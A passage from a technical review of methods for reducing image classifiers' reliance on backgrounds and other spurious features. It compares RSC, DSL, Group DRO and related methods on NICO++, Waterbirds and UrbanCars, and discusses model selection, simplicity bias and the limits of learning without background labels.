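| Without labels (MoCo-v2) | 43.4% | 57.3% | 58.0% | 71.1% |

When the backbone has been pretrained with labels, fine-tuning it on the NICO++ photographs adds only two points of accuracy, and fine-tuning it on Office-Home lowers accuracy. Most of the ability to recognise these objects in new contexts therefore comes from ImageNet, so a debiasing method has little left to improve. Calling this a "leak" may be too strong, since the backbone may have learned features that suit photographs in general. Either way, a comparison of pretrained networks partly measures how well each method preserves the features learned in pretraining.

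Yu and colleagues then compared ten methods on NICO++ from four starting points. They used the six publicly available contexts, which contain 60 classes and 88,866 images. For each method, they tried ten combinations of settings and ran the best one twice more. They held out two contexts at a time in these tests, but only one for the first row, where they followed DomainBed's rules.

| Starting point | Ordinary training | RSC | Difference |
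|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, pretrained with labels | 77.5% ± 0.1 | 78.1% ± 0.2 | +0.6 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained without labels | 71.1% ± 0.1 | 74.2% ± 0.5 | +3.1 |
| Transformer (ViT-B/16), pretrained without labels | 79.6% ± 0.2 | 79.7% ± 0.1 | +0.1 |
| ResNet-50, random weights | 49.1% ± 0.1 | 50.2% ± 0.6 | +1.1 |

The second row is the clear exception mentioned above. With the starting weights used in that row, RSC also beat ordinary training on PACS, VLCS, Office-Home and DomainNet, by 1.2 to 3.0 points. Averaged over the five datasets, it ranked second of the ten methods, compared with seventh when the starting weights came from pretraining with labels.

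Yu and colleagues emphasise that RSC also ranked second with the transformer, but there it barely beat ordinary training, which ranked fifth. RSC averaged 72.0% over the five datasets, and ordinary training averaged 71.8%.

The last row is also hard to reconcile with the idea that pretraining hides RSC's benefit. RSC gained only about one point when the network started from random weights, with no information from ImageNet. Larger gains were possible, since Mixup gained 9.7 points in the same test.

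### RSC and DSL on NICO++

The NICO++ paper contains the only retest here that covers both RSC and DSL, which it lists as StableNet. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 three times with each of 16 methods on six common contexts and tested it on the other four. In the first test, the new contexts are mixed and include winter, dark and outdoor scenes. In the second, they are all seasons or kinds of light (autumn, winter, dim and dark). The paper also reports two flexible tests, in which each class has its own mix of contexts.

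The table also includes the best of the other methods and a reference network trained on other photographs from the test contexts. SWAD and EoA both average the network's weights over many training steps, and EoA also combines several networks.

| Test | Ordinary training | RSC | DSL | Best other method | Reference network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed new contexts | 77.62% | 78.27% | 78.84% | 79.50% (SWAD) | 85.53% |
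| New seasons and light | 79.08% | 79.47% | 80.15% | 80.67% (EoA) | 86.29% |
| Flexible, random | 74.19% | 75.20% | 77.37% | 76.22% (EoA) | 84.60% |
| Flexible, compositional | 78.01% | 75.76% | 78.19% | 79.62% (EoA) | 86.18% |

DSL gains 1.2, 1.1, 3.2 and 0.2 points over ordinary training across the four tests. RSC gains 0.7, 0.4 and 1.0 points in the first three and loses 2.3 in the last. These gains are much smaller than the 8.1 and 5.9 points that Zhang and colleagues reported on the original NICO.

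Pretraining probably explains part of that change. The networks in the original NICO test started from random weights. The NICO++ paper's main text does not specify its networks' starting weights, but their accuracies near 78% match that of the network Yu and colleagues pretrained with labels. Yu and colleagues' network that started from random weights reached 49%.

Small gains can be more convincing on NICO++ than on PACS because accuracy varies less between runs. Zhang and colleagues measured standard deviations of 0.10 points for ordinary training and 0.05 for RSC and DSL. The standard error of a difference between three-run averages is then less than 0.1 points, using the formula above with each method's own standard deviation. DSL's gains in the first three tests are much larger than that. But the calculation covers only random variation in training, and in the flexible tests a different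 assignment of contexts to classes could also change the result.

Five of the six people who wrote the NICO++ paper also developed DSL. They knew best how to set up their own method, which could easily matter when the differences are about a point. The later comparison by Yu and colleagues comes from the same research group and leaves out DSL, so no independent group has confirmed DSL's gains in the retests described here.

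### The NICO Challenge

The organisers of the 2022 NICO Challenge gave teams part of NICO++ and tested their classifiers on new contexts. The rules banned outside data, including ImageNet, so every network had to start from random weights. *SimpleDG* (Lv, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes the entry that came second in both tracks.

Before choosing a method, they added their own augmentation to DomainBed and compared ordinary training with seven alternatives. They trained on images from the dim, grass, rock and water contexts and tested on images from the autumn and outdoor contexts. They used a fifth of the training images as validation data to choose the final network.

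| Method | Accuracy on autumn and outdoor |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.1% |
| SelfReg | 69.5% |
| MMD | 69.4% |
| SD | 69.3% |
| RSC | 69.0% |
| GroupDRO | 69.0% |
| CORAL | 68.6% |
| MixStyle | 68.3% |

Lv and colleagues do not report the number of runs or error margins, so the 1.1-point deficit is weak evidence that RSC is worse. It more strongly suggests that RSC adds little to a well-trained baseline. Yu and colleagues trained their network from random weights. With ordinary training it scored only 54.8% on autumn and 48.5% on outdoor, and RSC raised both figures slightly. Lv and colleagues' baseline was about 18 points higher, which may have left less for RSC to correct, though the two experiments also differ in other ways.

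The team therefore kept ordinary training and improved everything around it. The table shows the effect of each addition to a ResNet-101.

| Training | Accuracy | Added by this step |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 81.22% | |
| Random rotations, contrast changes and similar edits | 82.85% | 1.6 |
| Stronger blending of pairs of images | 84.58% | 1.7 |
| Swapping the broad colour and light patterns of two images | 85.61% | 1.0 |
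| Extra training at higher resolution | 86.01% | 0.4 |
| Averaging several networks | 87.86% | 1.9 |

The three augmentation steps each add 1.0 to 1.7 points, similar to DSL's gains of 1.2 and 1.1 points in the first two NICO++ tests. If only the new method in a comparison used such augmentation, it could appear two or three points better without reducing the network's reliance on backgrounds.

The last figure equals the team's score on the challenge's public test images, so Lv and colleagues probably measured all these steps there. Their entry scored 74.7% on the organisers' hidden test. Harder images seem to be the main reason for the drop, because the winning entry also fell, from 88.2% to 75.7%.

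### Choosing settings and checkpoints

Every experiment needs a rule for choosing the settings and the checkpoint to test. In *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022) found that three of the four earlier debiasing studies they examined did not specify their rule. The fourth used a validation set with equal numbers of typical and exceptional images. Building such a set requires knowing which images are exceptions, such as cows on snow, and takes some of these rare images away from training.

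The obvious rule, choosing the network with the highest accuracy on ordinary validation images, favours networks that rely on the background. Lee and colleagues propose the Align-Conflict score instead. If $a$ is the accuracy on images that fit the usual pattern and $c$ is the accuracy on exceptions, the score is their harmonic mean:

$$\mathrm{AC}=\frac{2ac}{a+c}$$

Suppose that 10% of the validation images are exceptions and 50% of the test images are:

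| | Accuracy on typical images | Accuracy on exceptions | Ordinary validation accuracy | AC score | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 95% | 40% | 89.5% | 56% | 67.5% |
| Network B | 85% | 75% | 84.0% | 80% | 80.0% |

Selecting by validation accuracy would give A, while selecting by AC score would give B, which is 12.5 points better on the test. But computing the AC score requires labels marking the exceptions in the validation images. Yu and colleagues object to similar rules, arguing that a method advertised as needing no such labels should not use them for model selection either.

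Choosing checkpoints on the test images gives an even larger advantage. On PACS, Zhang and colleagues found that this raised the accuracy of ordinary training by 2.7 points, compared with choosing them on validation images from the training domains. The increase was 0.9 points for RSC and 1.0 for DSL. On NICO++, it was 0.4 points for ordinary training and 0.1 for both RSC and DSL.

Yu and colleagues suggest testing each network on several new contexts, because settings that happen to suit one context are less likely to suit them all. They trained on three NICO++ contexts and tested on grass, outdoor and water. Choosing the settings separately for each test context, using its test images, gained 1.3 points over choosing them without test images. When the same settings had to be used for all three contexts, the gain fell to 0.7 points. With autumn, rock and dim as the test contexts, it fell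 from 0.5 points to 0.1.

### Strong and weak correlations

Lee and colleagues also found that many debiasing studies test only extreme biases, in which at most 5% of the training images are exceptions. They retested eight methods, none of them among the four in this report, with exceptions as 0.5% to 20% of the training images. One of their datasets was Waterbirds, which shows water birds and land birds against backgrounds of water or land. For each method, they trained a ResNet-18 from random weights five times and chose settings by the AC score.

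| Exceptions in training | Ordinary training | Softcon | Best of the other seven methods | Methods that beat ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 64.2% | 78.0% | 70.1% | 6 of 8 |
| 1% | 64.3% | 77.7% | 76.3% | 6 of 8 |
| 2% | 68.9% | 78.0% | 77.0% | 3 of 8 |
| 5% | 73.2% | 78.0% | 74.9% | 4 of 8 |
| 20% | 79.2% | 77.9% | 79.7% | 4 of 8 |

When 20% of the images are exceptions to the correlation, the best method gains only half a point. DSL's gain on the MNIST-M digits also grew as the correlation strengthened, and was largest at 95%. NICO's contexts usually predict the class less strongly than that, so even a method that works as intended might gain only a few points on NICO.

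Softcon's nearly constant accuracy of 78% is somewhat suspicious, because about 78% of the birds in the standard Waterbirds test set are land birds. A classifier that labeled every picture "land bird" would reach the same accuracy. If Softcon did this, its apparent gain of 14 points in the first row has nothing to do with debiasing.

### Statistical tests of texture debiasing

In *BiasBed*, Kalischek, Daudt and colleagues (2022) studied a related problem, the tendency of networks to recognise objects by texture instead of shape. They trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet, with ten runs for each method, and tested them on images that remove or change the texture. The ten runs of ordinary training scored between 73.1% and 73.6% on photographs, but between 17.9% and 28.9% on drawings that kept only the objects' edges. Comparing a single run of each method could therefore show a gain or loss of several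 points on the drawings by chance, even when accuracy on photographs is almost identical.

Kalischek and colleagues used significance tests instead of comparing averages. The Friedman test ranks the methods on each dataset and checks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. If they do, the Nemenyi test compares the methods in pairs. Kalischek and colleagues conclude that current methods do not significantly outperform ordinary training on the texture datasets.

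That conclusion partly reflects how demanding the test is. With eight methods and six datasets, one method must rank 4.3 places higher than another on average for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Ranks also ignore the size of a gain. Training on stylised images raised accuracy from about 22% to 54% on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, a gain far larger than the variation between runs. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 73% to 55%. A method can therefore have a large effect on one dataset even if the test finds no significant difference across a varied group of them.

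### A comparison of 26 methods

*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these studies, with more than 100,000 trained networks. It covers 26 methods and 168 pairs of training and test sets, but none of the four methods discussed here.

Of the 168 pairs, 165 come from five datasets with labels for several attributes, such as an object's colour, size and background. Jeon and colleagues used these labels to create three kinds of shift and combine them. In one, an attribute predicts the class in all but 1% of the training images. In another, some values of an attribute are rare in training, and in the third, some are missing. The other three pairs contain wildlife photographs, satellite images and tissue scans with natural shifts.

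| Approach (average of its methods) | Attribute datasets, random weights | Attribute datasets, pretrained | Natural shifts, random weights | Natural shifts, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 62.4% | 81.5% | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| Standard augmentation | 69.8% | 83.7% | 51.2% | 68.3% |
| Debiasing methods | 64.7% | 77.8% | 47.9% | 61.5% |
| Reweighting for rare groups | 61.6% | 78.5% | 44.3% | 63.3% |
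| Generalising from one domain | 63.2% | 80.7% | 53.4% | 67.8% |
| Removing unstable features | 60.5% | 81.0% | 47.6% | 63.9% |

Jeon and colleagues conclude that simple augmentation works best overall. The table supports this for pretrained networks and for the attribute datasets. But all four augmentation methods did worse than the ordinary network on natural shifts when starting from random weights.

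Some specialised methods helped on the attribute datasets when training began from random weights. PnD, which detects and removes spurious correlations, gained 5.7 points, and OccamNets, which favour simpler explanations, gained 2.6. After pretraining, both scored 3.9 points below the ordinary network.

The study also reports that a method that helps with one kind of shift tends to help with the others. In *OoD-Bench*, by contrast, Ye and colleagues found that most methods beat ordinary training on at most one kind. The choice of methods may explain the difference, since augmentation, which adds many kinds of variety, did especially well in the newer study.

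### The case for the methods

Supporters of RSC and DSL can object that DomainBed mostly tests the wrong problem. Its PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet datasets change the style of the images, for example from photographs to sketches, whereas a photograph of a cow on snow changes only the background. A method could reduce reliance on backgrounds without helping with sketches. This objection is stronger for DSL than for RSC, because RSC was introduced with PACS as its main evidence.

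DSL's best result comes from the flexible tests on NICO++, which are closer to the original problem. In the random version, where a learned link between context and class can mislead the network, DSL gains 3.2 points and closes almost a third of the gap to the reference network. It gains only 0.2 points in the compositional version, where the links between classes and their dominant contexts cannot mislead the network. A method that weakens spurious correlations should produce this difference, whereas a general improvement in training should help in both versions.

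Trying the same number of setting combinations for every method can also be unfair. Ordinary training has fewer settings than most alternatives, so 20 random combinations cover its possibilities more thoroughly. The range of values searched also matters. MMD, a method that makes features from different domains more alike, scored 23.4% ± 9.5 on DomainNet in DomainBed. Yu and colleagues found that its training loss did not fall with DomainBed's original range. After they changed the range, MMD reached 39.3% with a ResNet-50 pretrained without labels, the same as ordinary training. Some poor results in large comparisons may therefore reflect unsuitable settings, although nobody has shown that this happened to RSC.

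Average accuracy can also hide improvements in the contexts that matter most. If a rare context makes up 5% of the test images, a ten-point gain there raises overall accuracy by only half a point. Even an average that weights contexts equally can hide differences between them. In the first NICO++ test, ordinary training did worst on outdoor scenes, with 73.3% accuracy. RSC raised this by 3.4 points and DSL by 2.9, compared with average gains of 0.7 and 1.2 across contexts.

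The second NICO++ test does not show this pattern. Its hardest context was dim light, where RSC gained 0.4 points and DSL 0.3. JiGen gained 3.2 points on outdoor scenes, so the improvement there wasn't specific to RSC and DSL. To test the argument properly, researchers would need to report accuracy for every combination of class and context.

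## Why is it hard to separate object from background without background labels?

RSC, CNBB and DSL learn from photographs and class labels alone. However many photographs there are, this data cannot show which of two predictive features is spurious. Any preference for the object must therefore come from an assumption, and each method relies on a different one.

### Two worlds with the same training data

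If photographs labeled 0 mostly show cows on grass and those labeled 1 mostly show dogs on snow, the labels could refer to the animals or to the backgrounds. An algorithm that receives only the pixels and the numeric labels cannot tell which.

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives an exact version of this problem with two features, which we can call shape and background. The training data combine two collections of equal size. In world A the label depends on the shape, and in world B it depends on the background.

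| | Collection | Shape agrees with label | Background agrees with label |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 1 | 75% | 80% |
| | 2 | 75% | 90% |
| World B | 1 | 80% | 85% |
| | 2 | 70% | 85% |

Mixing the two collections makes the worlds look identical. In both, shape and background agree with the label in 63.75% of the images, only the shape agrees in 11.25%, only the background in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. A training algorithm will therefore learn the same classifier in both worlds. If the unreliable feature agrees with the label in only 10% of the test images, a classifier that uses only the background scores 10% in world A and 85% in world B, while one that uses only the shape scores 75% in world A and 10% in world B.

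Lin and colleagues built both cases from coloured digits, with colour in place of the background. They tested two methods that use a first network's mistakes to find exceptions. LfF (Learning from Failure) gives the images that the first network gets wrong more weight when training a second network, and EIIL uses the first network to divide the images into artificial environments. They gave IRM the two real collections separately.

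| Training | Test accuracy when shape is right | Test accuracy when colour is right |
|---|---|---|
| On the right feature only | 72.1% | 85.0% |
| IRM, collections kept separate | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |

Ordinary training and LfF rely mostly on colour in both worlds, and EIIL relies on shape, so each does well in one world and badly in the other. Only IRM does well in both, because it uses the separate collections to identify the feature whose accuracy stays the same across them.

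### What the theorems require

Lin and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Let $X_v$ be the features with a stable link to the label and $X_s$ the spurious ones. For any mixed distribution *P*(*X*, *Y*) in which spurious features occur, there is another division into stable features $X'_v$ and spurious features $X'_s$ that produces the same distribution, with

$$X'_v\neq X_v\qquad\text{and}\qquad X'_v\cap X_s\neq\emptyset$$

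The same data always fit another explanation in which a spurious feature counts as stable. Even if that explanation is absurd, ruling it out requires knowledge from outside the data.

One source of such knowledge is a record *Z* that comes with each photograph, such as its date or location. The ZIN method looks for a function ρ that uses *Z* to sort the images into groups in which the spurious features behave differently. Write *H*(*Y* | ·) for the lowest average loss with which anyone could predict the label from the given information. ZIN finds the stable features if two conditions hold, along with some technical assumptions:

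$$H(Y\mid X_v,\rho(Z))=H(Y\mid X_v)\quad\text{for every }\rho$$

$$H(Y\mid X_s^k)-H(Y\mid X_s^k,\rho(Z))\ge C>0\quad\text{for each spurious feature }X_s^k\text{ and some }\rho$$

Suppose *Z* is the month. The first condition is that once the shape is known, the month gives no further information about which animal is shown. This fails if the shape is sometimes unclear and people photograph more cows in summer. The second condition is that the link between grass and cows changes over the year. Lin and colleagues show that ZIN fails if either condition is not met.

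The useful signal can also be small. In world A, separating the collections reduces the lowest loss achievable with the background alone from 0.423 to 0.413, while the loss with the shape stays at 0.562. According to *ProME* (2026), methods of this kind can miss a shortcut that varies only weakly.

Groups made from the images and labels do not satisfy the first condition. Someone could put every image whose shape agrees with its label in one group and the rest in another, which would make the shape look unstable too. EIIL has this weakness because it can assign each image to a group separately.

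Real environments are not always enough either. Deng and Jia (2023), in *Counterfactual Supervision-Based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give an example in which a background feature is 1 for one class and −1 for the other in the first environment, and 0.5 and −0.5 in the second. A classifier that uses only the feature's sign makes no mistakes in either environment, so IRM can accept it. If the signs reverse at test time, it gets every image wrong. They argue that this is likely with images, because many background features make the classes easy to separate in a few environments.

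One solution is an algorithm that pushes the features a classifier uses to opposite extremes and asks a person to label each altered example. If the label stays the same, those features are spurious, and the algorithm removes them. The algorithm's guarantee covers linear classifiers.

### The assumption behind each method

RSC assumes that the features it leaves visible include the object, which fails if they are only other parts of the scenery.

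CNBB and DSL assume that the network already has separate features for the object and the background, and that the object's features alone determine the label. The coloured digits violate the second assumption, since each feature adds information about the label. Both methods would also treat the two worlds alike, because they receive the same images and labels in both.

CGN assumes its designers' division of an image into shape, texture and background, which does not cover a bias in pose. Using only the shape head would settle which of the two worlds to assume, but that choice would be wrong for someone classifying landscapes.

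### Simplicity bias

When a network can fit the training data using either the object or the background, its own biases determine which one it uses. Networks usually learn the simplest predictive feature first and may never learn the others, a tendency called simplicity bias.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* with images made of two halves. Images in one class have a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, and images in the other have a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Either half alone is enough to predict the class. They trained four standard networks, including a ResNet-50, on 50,000 of these images, and all four reached 100% accuracy.

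To find out which half the networks used, Shah and colleagues replaced one half at a time with the same half of a randomly chosen image. Replacing the photographs had no effect on the predictions, but replacing the digits reduced accuracy to chance. The photographs were learnable, since a GoogLeNet trained on them alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

A network can rely on a simple feature even when more complex ones predict the labels better. In a synthetic test, Shah and colleagues combined a simple feature that predicted 95% of the labels with several complex features that each predicted all of them. Small networks relied only on the simple feature and scored 94 to 95%. Without that feature, they learned the complex ones and scored 100%.

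Reweighting could not change the result of the two-halves experiment, because every image with a 0 also has a car. RSC could in principle do better by hiding the digit's features until the network learns the vehicle. Ordinary dropout did not help in tests by Shah and colleagues, but it hides features at random instead of targeting the ones the network relies on most.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that this result is less absolute than it appeared. It reports that networks trained on the same task do respond to the photographs when one examines only their top-ranked components. These networks may therefore contain information about the vehicle that doesn't affect their final answer.

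Simplicity is also an unreliable sign that a feature is spurious. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) added a misleading pixel to images of digits and compared two training algorithms, standard gradient descent and Muon. Gradient descent, which favors simple features more strongly, did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the more dominant feature. Muon did better when the pixel was brighter, because it learns both features at about the same time.

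The amount of training data also affects which features a network learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as a trade-off between the simplicity of a rule and the number of errors it leaves. With more images, a complex rule is worth learning if it predicts better. The network can then switch from using the grass to using the cow's shape, but it can also switch to complex background features that are just as unreliable. If grass and shape predict the label equally well, more images of the same kind do not favor a switch to shape.

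### Contexts missing from the training data

The problem is most severe when the training set has no exceptions. Suppose it contains 100 cows on grass, 100 dogs on snow and nothing else. A classifier that uses only the shape and one that uses only the background can both have a loss $\ell_i$ of practically zero on every image *i*. Then, for any finite weights $w_i$:

$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i^{\text{shape}}\approx\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i^{\text{background}}\approx 0$$

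No weighting of the photographs favours shape over background. Adding one cow on snow would give shape an advantage, but to balance the cows' backgrounds, that photograph would have to count as much as all 100 cows on grass. A network with millions of parameters could memorise it and still use the background for all the others.

In many NICO splits, a context is missing from one class but present in others, so it counts as evidence against that class. Reweighting can weaken this link by giving pictures with that context less weight, but it can remove the link only by discarding those pictures.

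The table shows which kinds of change each method could help with in principle, provided its own assumption holds.

| Change between training and test | RSC | CNBB and DSL | CGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation shift, some exceptions in training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Correlation shift, no exceptions in training | Possibly | No | Yes |
| Diversity shift, such as a first beach picture | Indirectly | Indirectly | Yes, if the generator can draw beaches |
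| New pose | Possibly | Possibly | No |

"Indirectly" means that a network that relies more on the animal is less likely to be misled by sand, even though it isn't trained to ignore sand. RSC's "possibly" in the second row means that RSC could lead the network to learn both shape and background. The network's answer for a cow on snow would then depend on which of the two has more influence overall.

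### The Whac-A-Mole study

Photographs often contain several spurious features. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, tested whether reducing a network's reliance on one shortcut increases its reliance on another. Each image in their dataset, UrbanCars, shows a car and a second object pasted onto a background. The network has to classify the car as an "urban" type, such as a sedan, or a "country" type, such as a truck. The backgrounds and second objects are also either urban, such as an alley and a fire hydrant, or country, such as a forest road and a cow.

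In the training set of *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023), the background matches the type of car in 95% of the images, and a second object matches it equally often. Within each type of car, the two vary independently, so both fail to match in only 0.25% of the images, or 20 of the 8,000 listed in the supplement. In the test set, all combinations are equally common.

The study compares accuracy on the training mix with accuracy on images where the background, the object or both are unusual. It doesn't test RSC, CNBB, CGN or DSL. It does test GroupDRO, which concentrates training on the group with the highest loss and needs labels for the shortcuts. CutMix pastes a piece of one image into another. CF+F, which alters the suspected shortcuts in the training images, is the closest to CGN.

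| Training | Accuracy on training mix | Points lost, unusual background | Points lost, unusual object | Points lost, both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| CutMix | 96.6% | 45.0 | 4.8 | 86.5 |
| CF+F | 96.8% | 16.0 | −0.4 | 19.4 |
| EIIL, first network trained for 1 epoch | 95.5% | 4.2 | 24.7 | 44.9 |
| EIIL, first network trained for 2 epochs | 95.5% | 21.5 | 6.8 | 49.6 |
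| GroupDRO, background labels | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| GroupDRO, object labels | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| GroupDRO, both kinds of label | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

The two EIIL rows reflect the order in which the network learns. After one epoch (one pass through the training images), an ordinary network's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the second object in 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. The first network's mistakes therefore point to the background after one epoch and more to the object after two, so EIIL corrects a different shortcut each time.

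Li and colleagues also ran eight tests in which a method had labels for only one shortcut. The loss from the other shortcut grew in all eight, by 2 to 45 points. Some of the smaller changes elsewhere mean little, because each of the three losses depends on about 125 of the 500 test images. The 0.7-point increase for CF+F, for example, amounts to about one image.

The evidence from ordinary photographs is weaker. Li and colleagues found that many of ImageNet's pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark. When they added a similar watermark to all the test images, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Retraining the final layer with altered backgrounds reduced the BG-gap from 5.2 points to 4.7. The watermark then raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30, a difference of only three of the 50 carton images in the test. The drop in accuracy across all classes hardly changed.

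Last Layer Ensemble trains a separate final layer for each kind of altered image and learns how much weight to give each layer for a new image. It reduced all three accuracy losses on UrbanCars, but someone has to name the shortcuts in advance.

### Does correcting one shortcut strengthen another?

A network can make more mistakes on unusual backgrounds without relying more on the background. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) shows this with a linear model in which each clue adds to or subtracts from a score, and the answer is right if the score is positive. Suppose the car adds 1.2, the background 1.5 and a second object 1.0, but the background and second object subtract those amounts when they are unusual.

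| Photograph | No correction | Object corrected | Background corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both usual | 3.7 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Unusual background | 0.7 | −0.3 | 2.2 |
| Unusual object | 1.7 | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| Both unusual | −1.3 | −0.3 | 0.2 |

Correcting the object makes the network fail on unusual backgrounds. The misleading background still contributes 1.5, but the second object no longer offsets it. Even so, the worst score rises from −1.3 to −0.3. Alavi proves that in this model, worst-group accuracy never falls as training corrects more shortcuts.

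The UrbanCars results partly fit this account. In all eight tests with labels for one shortcut, the loss on images where both shortcuts were unusual shrank, even as one of the other losses grew. CutMix increased the loss on these images, but it does not target either shortcut, so the theorem does not cover it. The linear model also leaves out that deep networks can change how they use one feature when they stop using another.

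The example also shows that a method doesn't have to remove every shortcut. Correcting only the background makes all four scores positive, because the car then outweighs the second object. So partly reducing reliance on the background could be enough for RSC, CNBB and DSL if the object provides strong evidence.

### When weak assumptions are enough

The theorems show that no method can work on every possible dataset, but a method only needs to work on the datasets people use. On the digits where shape was the right feature, EIIL scored 67.2% with no information about the two collections, about the same as IRM, which was given that information. EIIL also helped on real satellite data. When Lin and colleagues trained networks to identify land cover outside Africa and tested them in Africa, ordinary training scored 58.3% and EIIL 64.8%. ZIN, which used each site's location, scored only slightly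 higher, at 66.1%. DSL's gain of 9.4 points on the digits with photographic backgrounds is similar evidence for its assumption.

Developers of such methods often accept the theoretical limit. *Discovering environments with XRM* (2023) presents a way to find environments without labels, but states that this is impossible without some knowledge of the causal structure. Validation data can also supply that knowledge. *ProME* learns its features without group labels but uses labelled validation images to adjust the classifier and choose its settings.

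Correlations in practice may also be weaker than in the tests. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, measure how much a feature value *a*, such as a grass background, changes the probabilities of the labels:

$$\rho_a=\mathrm{KL}\big(P(y),\,P(y\mid a)\big)$$

KL is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The prevalence of bias is the share of images with a feature value whose ρ exceeds a chosen threshold. In the original cow-and-dog set, ρ is 0.51 for both grass and snow, so the prevalence at a threshold of 0.1 is 1. If each animal were on its usual background only 60% of the time, ρ would be 0.02 for both, and the prevalence at the same threshold would be 0.

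At that threshold, Kuang and colleagues found a prevalence of 1 in the usual debiasing benchmarks, but only 0.08 for gender and skateboards in the COCO photographs and 0.15 for race and risk scores in COMPAS, a table of criminal records. When exceptions are as common as they are in COCO and COMPAS, there are many examples to reweight. Neither of these correlations involves backgrounds, so the figures for animals and vehicles could differ.

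Weak correlations create a different difficulty for methods such as LfF, which train a deliberately biased network and treat the images it misclassifies as exceptions. Kuang and colleagues found that these methods rely on bias being common. When few images contain a misleading feature, many of the network's mistakes are on images that are just hard to classify, and giving those images more weight does not make the classifier less dependent on the background. CNBB and DSL avoid this problem because they do not use a biased network, but they also have less to gain when the background is only a weak clue.

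## What do background labels, masks and large-scale pretraining add?

RSC, CNBB and DSL rely on assumptions about which features belong to the object. Other methods get this information from background labels, object masks or pretraining on a very large set of captioned images. Researchers have tested most of these methods on the Waterbirds dataset without comparing them with RSC, CNBB, CGN or DSL, so their gains are not directly comparable with those on NICO.

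### Group DRO and Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds by pasting cut-out photographs of birds onto scenes of land or water. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each kind appear on their usual background:

| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
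| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained in the ordinary way scored 97.3% on average, but only 60.0% on its worst group.

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) needs a background label for every training photograph. The labels divide the photographs into four groups, and training minimises the average loss of whichever group *g* is currently worst:

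$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)$$

Training only on the worst group at each step can be unstable. Group DRO instead gives each group a weight $q_g$ and raises it gradually while the group's loss $\ell_g$ is high:

$$q_g\leftarrow\frac{q_g\,e^{\eta\ell_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta\ell_h}}$$

If the loss stays at 0.1 in the two common groups and at 2.0 in the two rare ones, 100 updates with η = 0.01 raise the weight of each rare group from 25% to 43%. The network's parameters then change mostly in response to the rare groups.

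This works poorly if the network memorises the training images, because the loss is then close to zero in every group and there is no worst group to correct. Sagawa and colleagues therefore limited memorisation, either with a much stronger penalty on large network weights or by stopping training early.

| Training on Waterbirds | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|
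| Standard settings | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |

The same limits make ordinary training worse. A network that cannot memorise the 56 waterbirds on land can still get a low average loss while misclassifying them.

With settings tuned separately for each method, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% under ordinary training, 88.0% when the four groups were sampled equally often, and 91.4% under group DRO. Equal sampling alone therefore achieved 24 of the 28 points gained by group DRO, even though weighting the groups equally cut the effective sample size from 4,795 images to about 650. This shows that reweighting can greatly reduce the effect of backgrounds when the groups are known. CNBB and DSL try to achieve this kind of balance without background labels, and the harder part for them is finding suitable weights.

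Group DRO's results also depend on how researchers choose the checkpoint. Sagawa and colleagues chose it by worst-group accuracy on validation images, which therefore also need background labels. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, used ordinary validation accuracy, and group DRO reached only 82.2%, though their implementation may differ in other ways. Background labels can also increase reliance on a shortcut they don't cover. On UrbanCars, group DRO with background labels alone made the network more sensitive to unusual second objects.

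### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found a much cheaper correction that works about as well:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way.
2. Discard its final layer and keep the backbone fixed.
3. Compute the features of a smaller set of images in which every combination of class and background is equally common.
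4. Train a new final layer on these features.

The balanced set for Waterbirds came from the validation images. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, averaged over five runs. Accuracy on the training mix fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, as expected when the network relies less on an informative background.

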